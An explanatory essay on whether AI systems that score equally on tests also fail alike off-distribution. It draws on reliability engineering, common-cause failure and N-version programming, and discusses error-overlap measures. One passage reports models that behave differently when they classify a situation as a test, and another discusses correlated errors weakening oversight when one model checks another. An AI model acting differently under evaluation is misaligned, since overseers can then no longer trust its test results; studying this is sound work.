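# Whether AI systems that match on tests also fail alike off-distribution

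## What it means to match on tests and to fail alike

When two AI systems earn the same score on the same test, people tend to treat them as interchangeable. A company may replace one model with a cheaper one that scores equally well. This goes smoothly if both models fail in the same places, because users have already learned to work around those failures. A laboratory may use one language model, a program that generates text, to check the work of another, which is useful only if the two fail in different places. An equal score does not establish whether two systems fail in the same places. How much evidence it provides depends on what "match" and "fail alike" mean, since each has several meanings that differ greatly in strength.

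The problem is older than AI. Reliability engineers, who study how equipment breaks down, have long asked whether two pumps of the same make will fail on the same day, and software engineers have asked whether programs written by separate teams for the same task will fail together. AI adds a difficulty because nobody writes down the rule that a trained system follows, so engineers can't use a design document to predict what it will do with an untried input.

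### Training, testing and unfamiliar inputs

Developers build most current AI systems by machine learning. They take a large collection of examples, the training data, and run a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs fit those examples. A system could fit them by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back and score the system on those. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. The result is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly.

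A test's items come from a test distribution, which is the wider population of inputs together with how often each kind occurs. A score therefore measures performance on the sample and estimates performance on the population. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models that NIST tested may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The estimate is good for inputs of the same kind as the items but carries no statistical guarantee for other inputs.

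Off-distribution inputs, which much of the literature calls "out-of-distribution", differ in kind from the inputs in a system's training and tests. For a driving system trained and tested only on dry-weather footage, a snowstorm is an off-distribution input. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training", which taken literally covers almost every new photograph or sentence. Requiring a difference in kind excludes most of these, but there is no sharp line between inputs that differ in kind and those that don't.

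Applying the definition is harder still, because developers now train on vast crawls of the web and outsiders seldom know what a given model has seen. When the training data is open, *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, counts a dataset as off-distribution for a model if its overlap in meaning with that data is negligible. When a company keeps the data secret, the benchmark uses a drop in performance as evidence instead. The same photograph can therefore be off-distribution for one model and ordinary for another that was trained on similar images. Relying on a drop in performance also makes it hard to study whether systems fail together, because a researcher who selects inputs that models do badly on has already selected for shared failures.

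### Four grades of matching

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 inputs, and two systems, A and B, each fail 100 of them. A failure here is an incorrect output. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell include among failures cases where the system met its specification but the specification was inadequate, as is common with inputs that nobody foresaw.

Both systems score 90%, so they match in the weakest sense, *equal overall scores*. They may still have answered different items correctly. Averages can also hide differences in how failures are distributed. In an example from NIST, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question and more from question to question. Failures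 on the table problems therefore clustered on particular questions, while failures on the logic task depended more on the run.

*Equal answers item by item* is a stronger match. A and B give the same answer to each of the 1,000 questions, right or wrong, so they share all 100 failures on the test. Because many language models generate text partly at random, "the same answer" has to mean either the same answers in one recorded run or the same probabilities of each answer.

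*Equal behaviour in all normal use* extends the comparison beyond the test to all the conditions for which somebody has deployed the system. In automated driving, engineers write those conditions down as an operational design domain, which lists the geography, weather, roads and traffic a vehicle is meant to handle. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such a domain as part of any claim about performance, since a claim about a wider domain needs more evidence. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes its use as an open-ended domain, with too many possible situations for developers to anticipate and test.

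Testers can therefore only sample normal use. If A and B agree on 1,000 cases picked at random from it, testers can say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on no more than about 0.3% of cases, or 3,000 in every million. The sample also has to come from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a shift in response, separate from any shift in inputs, that occurs when a model classifies its situation as a test and behaves differently on the same task. Two models could agree on a whole benchmark and then disagree on identical questions from customers.

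The strongest match is equal outputs on every possible input, including inputs that no one will ever try. Only this grade of match logically guarantees that A and B share failures off-distribution. Weaker matches leave room for different failures. For example, one leap-year program might apply the full Gregorian rule, which makes every fourth year a leap year except century years not divisible by 400, while another counts every fourth year. The two programs agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing or using them on present-day dates can't reveal the difference, but the second program gets 2100 wrong.

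The same holds for any system. Its outputs on the inputs that anyone tests or normally uses don't determine its outputs on the rest. If ten inputs remain, with four possible answers to each, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different systems match all the observed outputs, and only one of them agrees with A on all ten.

| How A and B match | What follows on the test | What follows off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
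| Equal overall scores | Equal number of failures | Nothing |
| Equal answers item by item | Same failures, same wrong answers | Nothing |
| Equal behaviour in all normal use | Same failures on items that resemble normal use | Nothing |
| Equal outputs on every possible input | Same failures, same wrong answers | Same failures, same wrong answers |

"Nothing" in the last column means that nothing follows by logic alone. In practice, the data, the design and the training method make some of the million candidates far more likely than others. However, training procedures are often underspecified, meaning that they can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real systems with equal scores fail together, and experimenters first have to decide what to count.

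### Four grades of failing alike

Two systems can fail alike in four senses. The weakest is having the same *failure rate*. If A and B both went from 10% failures on the benchmark to 30% in snow, they would be equally fragile by this measure, but they could still fail on different snowy scenes. A stricter sense is failing on the *same inputs*, which engineers call coincident failure. Giving the *same wrong output* on those inputs is stricter still. The last sense is failing from the *same cause*.

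*SC3-Eval* (2026) concerns evaluators that generate video of what a robot would do, so that developers need not run every trial on a physical machine. Such an evaluator can get the robot's success rate right and still be wrong about which attempts fail and why. This matters to robotics researchers because an engineer can't decide from the success rate alone whether to repair the gripper or the vision system. *SC3-Eval* therefore sorts each attempt into one of four outcomes (no failure, or a failure to follow the instruction, to lift the object or to place it) and checks whether the generated attempt falls into the same category as the matching real one.

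Engineers have separate terms for failures that look alike and failures that share a cause. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the manner in which failure occurs, such as "does not open" for a valve. It defines *common mode failures* (2024) as failures of different items that have the same failure mode, and notes that their causes can differ. *Common cause failures* (2015) are failures of several items that result from a single cause, where the items would otherwise have been considered independent. For example, two valves may both stay shut, one because of rust and the other because of a cut cable, and so fail in the same mode from different causes. A single power surge may also jam one valve shut and another open, in which case the failures share a cause but not a mode.

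A description of an AI system's failure mode is more useful if it includes the inputs that trigger it, the wrong output and the cause, because the cause determines what will repair the failure and whether it will happen again on inputs nobody has tried.

Two systems can give the same output on every possible input for different reasons. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which go through quite different steps but always return the same sorted list. Faulty programs can also agree for different reasons. Suppose two calendar programs both include a 29 February in 2100. One programmer had never heard of the exception for century years. The other knew the full rule but typed 100 instead of 400, which cancels the exception entirely. The programs therefore agree on every year, although their mistakes have unrelated causes.

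### Counting shared failures

A and B each fail 100 of the 1,000 inputs. They can share anywhere from 0 to 100 of these failures. If the failures were statistically independent, B would have a one-in-ten chance of failing each input that A fails, so they would share 10 failures on average.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general relation. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates, and ρ for the correlation between failures when 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

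P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate under independence. The rest is the surplus, or with a negative ρ the deficit, that comes from the failures' tendency to fall together or apart. Whatever the correlation, the joint rate has limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The two systems can share no more failures than the better one has. If their failure rates add up to more than 1, they must both fail on some of the same inputs. Gorbett and colleagues apply these relations to pairs of language models that judge false claims, but they hold for any two systems and any set of inputs.

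Now suppose A and B share 40 failures, so their joint failure rate is 0.04. If they failed independently, that rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The square-root term is 0.09, so 0.04 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which gives ρ ≈ 0.33.

| Failures A and B share | Correlation ρ | Inputs that exactly one system fails | Inputs on which both are right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 | 0 | 180 | 820 |
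| 40 | 0.33 | 120 | 880 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the row for 40, the systems fail together four times as often as they would if their failures were independent, which would alarm an engineer who had counted on independence. But each system also fails on 60 inputs that the other gets right. If B served as a check on A, and someone looked into all 120 disagreements, B would still expose 60 of A's 100 failures. The systems' failures are strongly correlated, yet most of them are different, so writers can accurately stress either point from the same data.

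Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in the text outputs of paired open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The correlation can be positive without a shared flaw, because some inputs are hard for every system and increase the overlap in errors even between systems with nothing else in common.

A given correlation matters more when failures are rare. If ρ stays at 0.33 but each system fails on only 1% of inputs, the joint failure rate under independence would be 0.0001, or 1 input in 10,000. The correlation adds 0.0033, which raises the rate to 34 in 10,000. That is 34 times the rate under independence, compared with four times when each system fails on 10% of inputs. When systems fail often, their individual failure rates can matter more than the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation accounted for only about half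 of the errors their models shared, so a more accurate checker could help more than a more different one.

When two systems fail at different rates, the correlation between their failures cannot reach 1. If A fails on 10% of inputs and B on 5%, both fail on 0.5% of inputs when their failures are independent, and on at most 5%. At that maximum, A fails on every input that B does, yet the correlation is only 0.69. A reader who assumes the maximum correlation is 1 will underestimate the overlap. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report the correlation as a fraction of the largest value that the two failure rates allow.

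### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two systems agree can mislead, because accurate systems agree often merely by being right. A and B each fail 10% of inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, they are both right or both wrong on 820 if their failures are independent, on 800 if they share no failures, and on 880 if they share 40. C and D each fail 1% of inputs and share no failures, but they agree on 98% of inputs, which makes them look more alike than A and B do at 88% agreement with 40 shared failures.

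Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure, error consistency, that removes this effect. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists devised to compare human raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their failure rates. When A and B share 40 failures, they are both right on 840 inputs and both wrong on 40, so observed agreement is 0.88. Expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

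κ equals the correlation whenever two systems have the same failure rate, as they do here, so its lower limit is also −0.11. The two measures differ when the failure rates differ. For the pair with failure rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible κ is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the correlation.

The later paper *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model in which one system copies the other's result with some probability and otherwise responds independently at the same accuracy. When the two systems are equally accurate, κ is exactly the copying probability, though the systems need not actually copy each other. In the example, B would copy A on a third of the inputs. Of A's 100 failures, B would reproduce about 33 by copying and fail a tenth of the other 67 on its own, for a total of about 40.

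In the same paper, Klein and colleagues show that small tests give imprecise estimates of κ. In their simulations of pairs of systems, the uncertainty around κ still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials. For A and B, a standard large-sample formula puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.24 to 0.43 with 1,000 inputs. With 160 inputs, the number of line drawings in one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, it would run from about 0.10 to 0.56. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons of image models with human observers, many of the reported differences between models were statistically insignificant, though the larger gap between humans and machines remained. They also recommend comparing systems of similar accuracy where possible. In the extreme case where one system makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is zero no matter which inputs the second system gets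 wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues developed the measure to find out whether image-recognition networks see as people do. They tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of human observers, the same as for A and B. It was 0.07 between humans and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network with a brain-inspired design. These models predate 2020, but the figures illustrate low and high values. Systems that use the same method should make similar errors, but different methods can also produce similar errors, so a high κ does not establish a shared method.

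### Wrong in the same way

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if model A answers "cat" and model B answers "lorry" to a picture of a dog, that counts as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and propose a variant that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The variant also uses the probability a model assigns to each answer, so two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between the same two options count as nearly alike.

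A simpler measure is agreement when both are wrong, which is the fraction of shared failures on which two systems give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses it instead of overall agreement because accurate models agree on so many correct answers. If A and B give the same wrong answer on 24 of their 40 shared failures, their agreement when both are wrong is 0.60. They give different wrong answers on the other 16, so the number of inputs on which their outputs differ rises from 120 to 136.

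Whether 0.60 is high depends on how many wrong answers there are to choose from. With four options per question, three are wrong, and two systems that picked among those three at random would agree a third of the time, or on about 13 of the 40. Kim and colleagues worked with two collections of model answers. In one, every question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 1/3, and pairs of models averaged 0.60. In the other, most questions had ten options, random choice would give 0.127, and the average was 0.42. Random choice is a rather low baseline, since writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong option, and some of the agreement above chance may reflect those tempting options more than any similarity between the models. The measure is useless on yes-or-no questions, because two systems that both get one wrong must have given the same answer.

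The measure also does not show how often both systems are wrong. A pair that shares only one failure and gives the same wrong answer on it scores a perfect 1, while a pair with 90 shared failures and 45 identical wrong answers scores 0.5. Any report of the measure should therefore include the joint failure rate.

None of these counts identifies the cause of the errors. The 24 identical wrong answers might come from one misleading passage in both systems' training data, or from unrelated defects that lead to the same option. To find out which, someone has to change the suspected cause and see whether both failures go away, or examine how each system was made.

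## Why manufactured parts that pass the same tests fail differently

Herbert Simon observed in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that a bridge in ordinary service is just a fairly even surface for vehicles, and that only an overload reveals the properties of its materials. A steel bridge and a concrete one can carry the same traffic for decades. Under too heavy a load, the steel bridge may sag visibly before it gives way, while the concrete one may snap without warning if its builders reinforced it badly.

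According to Simon, designers adapt the inside of a device to its job. Very different mechanisms can do that job equally well in easy conditions, so an observer sees no difference between them until conditions get harder. A pendulum clock and a battery clock both tell the time in a living room, but on a rolling ship the pendulum clock goes wrong while the battery clock keeps running.

An undated blog post, *When your machine collapses*, describes two toy machines that both multiply a number by a fixed amount. If one internal part breaks and outputs a constant 1, the result depends on which machine it was in, and the two machines have different numbers of ways to break. The blogger suspects that any two machines that work alike and fail alike must be the same inside, but calls this a gut feeling. The claim is probably too strong, since a big enough flood will destroy every bridge on a river,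 whatever the bridges are made of.

### What form, fit and function leave out

Manufacturers rely on interchangeable parts, which buyers can use without knowing what is inside them. A mechanic can replace a worn pump with any pump that matches it in form (shape, size and weight), fit (how it joins neighbouring parts) and function (the work it does in service). Two pumps can match in all three respects even if one would leak for weeks before stopping and the other would seize without warning.

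A buyer can add a reliability requirement, for example that 99% of units must survive 1,000 hours. This limits how many units fail by then, but not how they fail or what happens afterwards. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of its engineering statistics handbook, separates two quantities that buyers often confuse. Quality is the share of units that meet their specification when customers start to use them, which is what an acceptance test at the factory measures. Reliability concerns how many still meet it after a week, a month or a year.

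### Where the differences come from

Some parts fail differently because their material has different flaws. A casting breaks at its worst flaw, so two castings with the same average strength can break at different loads and in different places. Both castings pass a test that stays below both loads.

Other differences arise between lots, the batches made in one run. Tools wear, an oven runs slightly hotter, or a chemical comes from a new source. Each change may leave every measured dimension within tolerance while altering something that inspectors don't measure. Parts from a second supplier differ more, because that supplier has its own machines and often its own internal design. The extreme case is counterfeiting, in which a dishonest dealer can strip a used chip from a scrapped circuit board and re-mark it as new. The chip may pass every functional test because it is the right chip, but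 part of its working life is already used up.

Samsung's Galaxy Note7 phone had trouble with both a second supplier and a later lot. The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, and reports of fires soon followed (Humrick, 2017, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*). Samsung blamed the batteries from one supplier, Samsung SDI, and switched to those of another, Amperex Technology. The first US recall notice, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016), offered owners a new Note7 "with a different battery". The new battery fitted the phone and powered it just as the old one had, but the replacement phones also caught fire, and Samsung stopped production in October.

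Samsung hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why Note7 batteries from two suppliers overheated. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) attributes the first supplier's failures to a pouch that was too small for the electrodes and damaged them at one corner. Every cell from this supplier that Samsung and Exponent examined had the damage. The second supplier's pouch was large enough, but poor welding had left tall, sharp points of metal on the positive tab. As the battery swelled and shrank with charging, these points pressed into the negative electrode opposite. Some cells also lacked a strip of protective tape. In both batteries, an internal short circuit overheated the cell, but the causes of the short circuit differed, so no single repair would have fixed both.

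Exponent had examined the second supplier's cells earlier and found nothing wrong with the pouch, the design or the manufacturing. The bad welds appeared only in cells that the supplier made later, so that investigation could not have found them. Samsung blamed the faults partly on the rush to replace the burning phones, according to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017). If so, the first supplier's failure helped cause the second's, and the two were not independent even though the defects were physically unrelated.

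The fires were also so rare that most tests would miss them. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) lists 96 US reports of overheating among about 1.9 million phones, or roughly 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 phones under the same conditions for the same time would have had about a 5% chance of producing even one case. Samsung eventually reproduced the failures in a purpose-built facility, where it tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries.

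### Equal survival at first, different survival later

Two lots can also have the same record at the end of a test and very different futures. To describe this, engineers use a survival curve, R(t), which is the share of units still working after t hours. One formula that fits many products is the Weibull model:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η, the characteristic life, is the time by which about 63% of units have failed, and β, the shape parameter, determines how the failure rate changes with age. NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours. If each pump runs 800 hours a year, about 30% fail within five years. By the same formula, only about 3% fail in the first year, so a one-year trial would miss most of the failures that occur within five years.

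The model has a good record and a theoretical basis. NIST notes that it can be derived for a product that fails when the first of many competing failure processes reaches its limit, as a chain breaks at its weakest link. This may explain why the model works well for capacitors, ball bearings and the strength of materials.

The failure rate, which counts only the units that are still working, follows from the survival formula. In an equivalent form to the one in Bricker, in *Weibull Distribution*, it is

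h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

If β is below 1, the rate falls with age, because the weak units fail early and the strong ones remain. If β equals 1, the rate is constant, and a working five-year-old unit is as good as a new one. If β is above 1, the rate rises as the units wear out. A used chip re-marked as new is therefore harmless if β is 1 but a serious risk if β is 3.

Many products go through all three patterns in turn. Their failure rate starts high and drops over some weeks or months, stays level for most of their useful life, and climbs at the end. Engineers call the graph of this the bathtub curve. A manufacturer can run new units for a while before shipping them, so that fewer early failures reach customers. Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis* calls this practice burn-in. A Weibull formula with a single β can describe any one part of the curve, but not all of it.

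Suppose 99% of the units in each of two lots survive 1,000 hours. For each lot, (1,000/η)^β then equals −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005. At 10,000 hours this quantity is 10^β times as large, so the share that survives is 0.99 raised to the power 10^β. That power is 10 for a lot with β = 1, so about 90% of its units survive, and 1,000 for a lot with β = 3, so about 4 units in 100,000 survive. The table adds a lot with β = 0.5.

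| Hours | Surviving, β = 0.5 | Surviving, β = 1 | Surviving, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 95% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 0.004% |

Recording when each failure occurred might distinguish these lots, though counting the survivors at 1,000 hours can't. If a buyer tests 1,000 units from each lot, about ten in each will fail. In the lot with β = 1, about five of the ten fail in the first 500 hours. In the lot with β = 3, only about one does, and the failures bunch towards the end. With 100 units per lot, the buyer would expect one failure in each, and one failure time gives very little information about β. NIST notes that the precision of such estimates depends more on the number of failures than on the number of units. Five failures among ten units give more information than two among a thousand, so very reliable products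 are the hardest to compare.

Even the 90% figure assumes that β stays at 1 from hour 1,000 to hour 10,000. A production lot can have a constant failure rate at 1,000 hours because it is on the flat part of the bathtub curve, and still begin to wear out at 6,000 hours, with nothing in the first 1,000 to warn the buyer.

### Making parts fail sooner

A 10,000-hour test takes almost 14 months, and some products have to last for decades. Engineers therefore run accelerated life tests, in which they expose units to more heat, voltage, humidity or vibration than customers would and use the results to estimate how long units would last in ordinary use. The estimate is valid only if the higher stress produces the same failures as ordinary use, but faster. NIST calls this true acceleration. Time to failure in ordinary use is then the time to failure in the test multiplied by a constant, the acceleration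 factor.

For failures that depend on chemical reactions or on atoms moving through a material, engineers often calculate the factor with the Arrhenius equation:

AF = exp[(ΔH/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and ΔH is the activation energy, which depends on the failure mechanism and the materials. The result depends heavily on ΔH. In NIST's example, a rise from 25 °C to 125 °C speeds up failure by a factor of 133 if ΔH is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0.

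Suppose a chip can fail through either of two mechanisms, one with each of these energies, and either would destroy it after 1,000 hours at 125 °C. At 25 °C, the lower-energy mechanism would take 133,000 hours, or about 15 years, and the higher-energy one about 2,000 years. An engineer who attributes all the test failures to the higher-energy mechanism and applies its factor will predict that the chip lasts about 2,000 years, when it will fail after about 15. For this reason, NIST advises engineers to sort failures by mode before analysing them, and warns that a single factor is unlikely to hold for more than one mechanism.

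The test is invalid when the stress introduces a failure mechanism that ordinary use never would. If the chip's plastic package softens at 120 °C, units in a 125 °C oven may fail because the package deforms. Customers using the chip at 25 °C will never have this problem, and the failures they will have may not have time to appear in the test. Stress can also suppress a real failure, as when a hot, dry oven prevents the corrosion that a damp kitchen would cause. Overloading Simon's bridge does reveal one of its properties, but that property may have no bearing on how the bridge will fail under normal traffic.

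Engineers can partly check whether a higher test stress has introduced a new failure mechanism. Under true acceleration, higher stress shortens all failure times by the same factor but doesn't change the Weibull shape parameter, β. If β is about 2 at 80 °C and at 100 °C but 0.7 at 125 °C, a new mechanism has probably appeared at 125 °C. The check needs enough failures at each temperature to estimate β, and it can miss a new mechanism with a similar β.

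### Defects that every unit shares

Units of the same part differ because of individual flaws and variation between lots and suppliers. A shared design makes them fail alike, because a mistake in the drawings goes into every unit. This matters most when engineers install a spare. If each of two pumps has a 0.001 probability of failing when a plant needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. If a single cause can disable both pumps, the probability is far higher.

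The simplest correction is the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause that takes out the whole group. It has nothing to do with the Weibull β, so the letter b stands for it in what follows. A risk handbook from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, divides a unit's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − b)Q, and a common-cause part, bQ. A redundant pair is lost if the common cause strikes or if both units fail separately:

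P(both fail) ≈ bQ + ((1 − b)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and b = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Both pumps fail together about 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though 95% of each pump's failures are unrelated to the other pump and the correlation between their failures is only 0.05.

| Share of failures with a common cause | One unit fails | Both of two fail | All of three fail |
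|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.000051 | 0.000050 |
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the middle row, a third pump barely reduces the risk because the common cause disables it too. Better pumps also help less, since halving Q cuts the risk only to about half when b = 0.05, compared with a quarter for an independent pair.

The beta factor exaggerates the problem for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause disables every pump, never just two out of three. The NRC's own plant models use the finer alpha factor model, which has a separate fraction for each number of units that fail together. Suppose that 5% of a pump's failures still have a shared cause, but 3% involve exactly one other pump and 2% involve both. The probability that all three fail is then about 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 under the beta factor. The alpha factor model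 needs more data, and the NRC still considers the beta factor useful where data on common causes are scarce.

Buying from a second manufacturer reduces b only if it changes what the units have in common. The NRC cautions that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. Units can also share an environment, operating conditions and a maintenance crew, so the NRC's models usually keep emergency diesel generators from different makers in one group. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pump packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps. The plant had two kinds of drive so that one fault would not stop both pumps, but the pumps themselves had similar parts. Humrick notes that the Note7 battery cells from both suppliers had a high energy density, which made a short circuit more likely to turn into a fire.

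In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events at US plants between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactors. Components in separate reactors can share a design but are less likely to share a room, a work schedule or a particular mistake by a technician. This suggests that such local conditions, rather than design alone, account for much of the coupling between failures. The 10% figure may be too low, though, because the database records events one reactor at a time and analysts have to compare reports to infer which events spanned several.

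It is even harder to justify redundant software by multiplying failure probabilities, because every copy of a program contains the same bugs. Even separately written programs did not fail independently in the experiments that *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) surveyed.

### Copies, training runs and factory units

For a learned system, much depends on what counts as a "unit". The weights of a trained model, the numbers that training adjusted, form a file that a computer can copy perfectly, so two copies are more alike than any two batteries from the same lot. Given the same input, settings and random choices, they compute the same output except for small rounding differences, which arise when chips add numbers in a different order and occasionally change which of two nearly equal answers the model gives. Simon remarked that when a computer works properly, one can tell hardly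 anything about its hardware from its behaviour, apart from its speed. A copy running on another company's chips is still, for most purposes, the same model.

For failures that the weights determine, copies of a model belong in the bottom row of the table, where a second or third unit adds no protection. A spare copy does help if a disk fails or a data centre loses power. It can also catch some chance errors, because a language model may get a question wrong in one run and right in the next.

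Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so a tester who finds that one copy gives a wrong answer has learned something about every copy, and can repeat the test without using anything up. Exponent, by contrast, had to dissect battery cells to find the damage, and its clean result for the second supplier's early cells didn't hold for the later ones. Test results for a model are no longer guaranteed to apply once the developer changes the weights, even if the product name stays the same, just as results for one lot of batteries may not apply to the next.

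Two training runs are more like two units from one manufacturing process. The developer uses the same data and design each time, but chance elements such as the starting weights differ, so the final weights differ too. Measuring how much this changes behaviour requires experiments that vary only the random seed, the number that fixes those chance elements. Models from rival developers are closer to parts from a second supplier, and in both cases it is uncertain how much the two sources have in common.

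The factory comparison is weakest on specification. A pump maker works from a drawing, and an inspector can measure each shaft against it. Developers have no such drawing for a network, only a score to improve, as if a factory shipped any object that pumped well enough on the test bench. Some of those objects might be nearly identical inside, and others might share almost no components.

A network's weights don't corrode or wear out as manufactured parts do, so it has no Weibull shape of its own. A copy that answers a question correctly today will answer it correctly in ten years on the same software and settings. But its inputs change as people ask new questions and cameras film new streets. The nearest equivalent of hours in service would be an input's distance from the training and test data, for which researchers have no agreed unit. Testers can approximate an accelerated test by blurring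 images or rewording questions, but they have no counterpart of the Arrhenius equation to convert a failure rate on heavily blurred images into a rate on ordinary ones. Heavy blur may also cause errors that no user will ever meet.

Physics also limits how a part can break. Metal fatigues, corrodes or melts, atoms migrate along a thin conductor, and engineers have a law for many of these processes. In a NIST formula for solder cracks, for example, the number of heating and cooling cycles to failure falls with roughly the square of the temperature swing, so doubling the swing leaves about a quarter of the cycles. An engineer can check which of these mechanisms apply to a new part. Neural networks have no comparable catalogue. Researchers have named many recurring errors, but they compiled those lists from failures already observed, and they have no theory for predicting which kinds are missing.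 A network's output format limits what a wrong answer can look like, but a language model's wrong answer can be almost any text.

Battery engineers knew that short circuits cause fires, but nobody measured the welds in time, and two defective designs or processes still reached the public within a few weeks. Knowing the mechanism did make Exponent's diagnosis useful. A weld tall enough to bridge the gap to the opposite electrode is dangerous in any cell of that design, so an inspector can look for it in the next lot. Someone who finds a wrong answer from a neural network usually can't identify an equivalent defect, and so has much less to go on in predicting which other inputs will fail or whether a second network has the same problem.

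## Whether programs written independently fail independently

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and L. Chen proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. The programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. The method relies on the possibility that separately written versions, unlike copies of one program, will not share the same bugs.

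Suppose each of three versions of a program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. With five versions, a majority fails on about 1 input in 100 million. Engineers wanted to calculate failure rates this low because they could not demonstrate them by testing. Aviation authorities expect the most critical flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in an average of 10,000 hours between failures requires about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure. At that ratio, a billion hours would require about half a million years of testing. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet the target if their failures were independent.

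Multi-version programming was in use by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes these systems and two bolder proposals. One was to test programs by running them against each other and treating agreement as proof of a correct answer. The other was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists and rely on voting among them to make up for their low quality. Both proposals assume that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake.

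### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that programs written independently fail independently, because people often get the same parts of a hard problem wrong even when they work apart. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a small anti-missile program. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier project. The students could use any books but could not consult one another.

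Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that a common set would not filter the same mistakes out of all of them. Nine programs from Virginia and 18 from Irvine qualified. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

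All 27 programs therefore started with the same perfect test record. But passing 200 tests in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that a program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs, and the programs' failure rates differed greatly below that limit. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, almost 1%, and the average was 702 failures.

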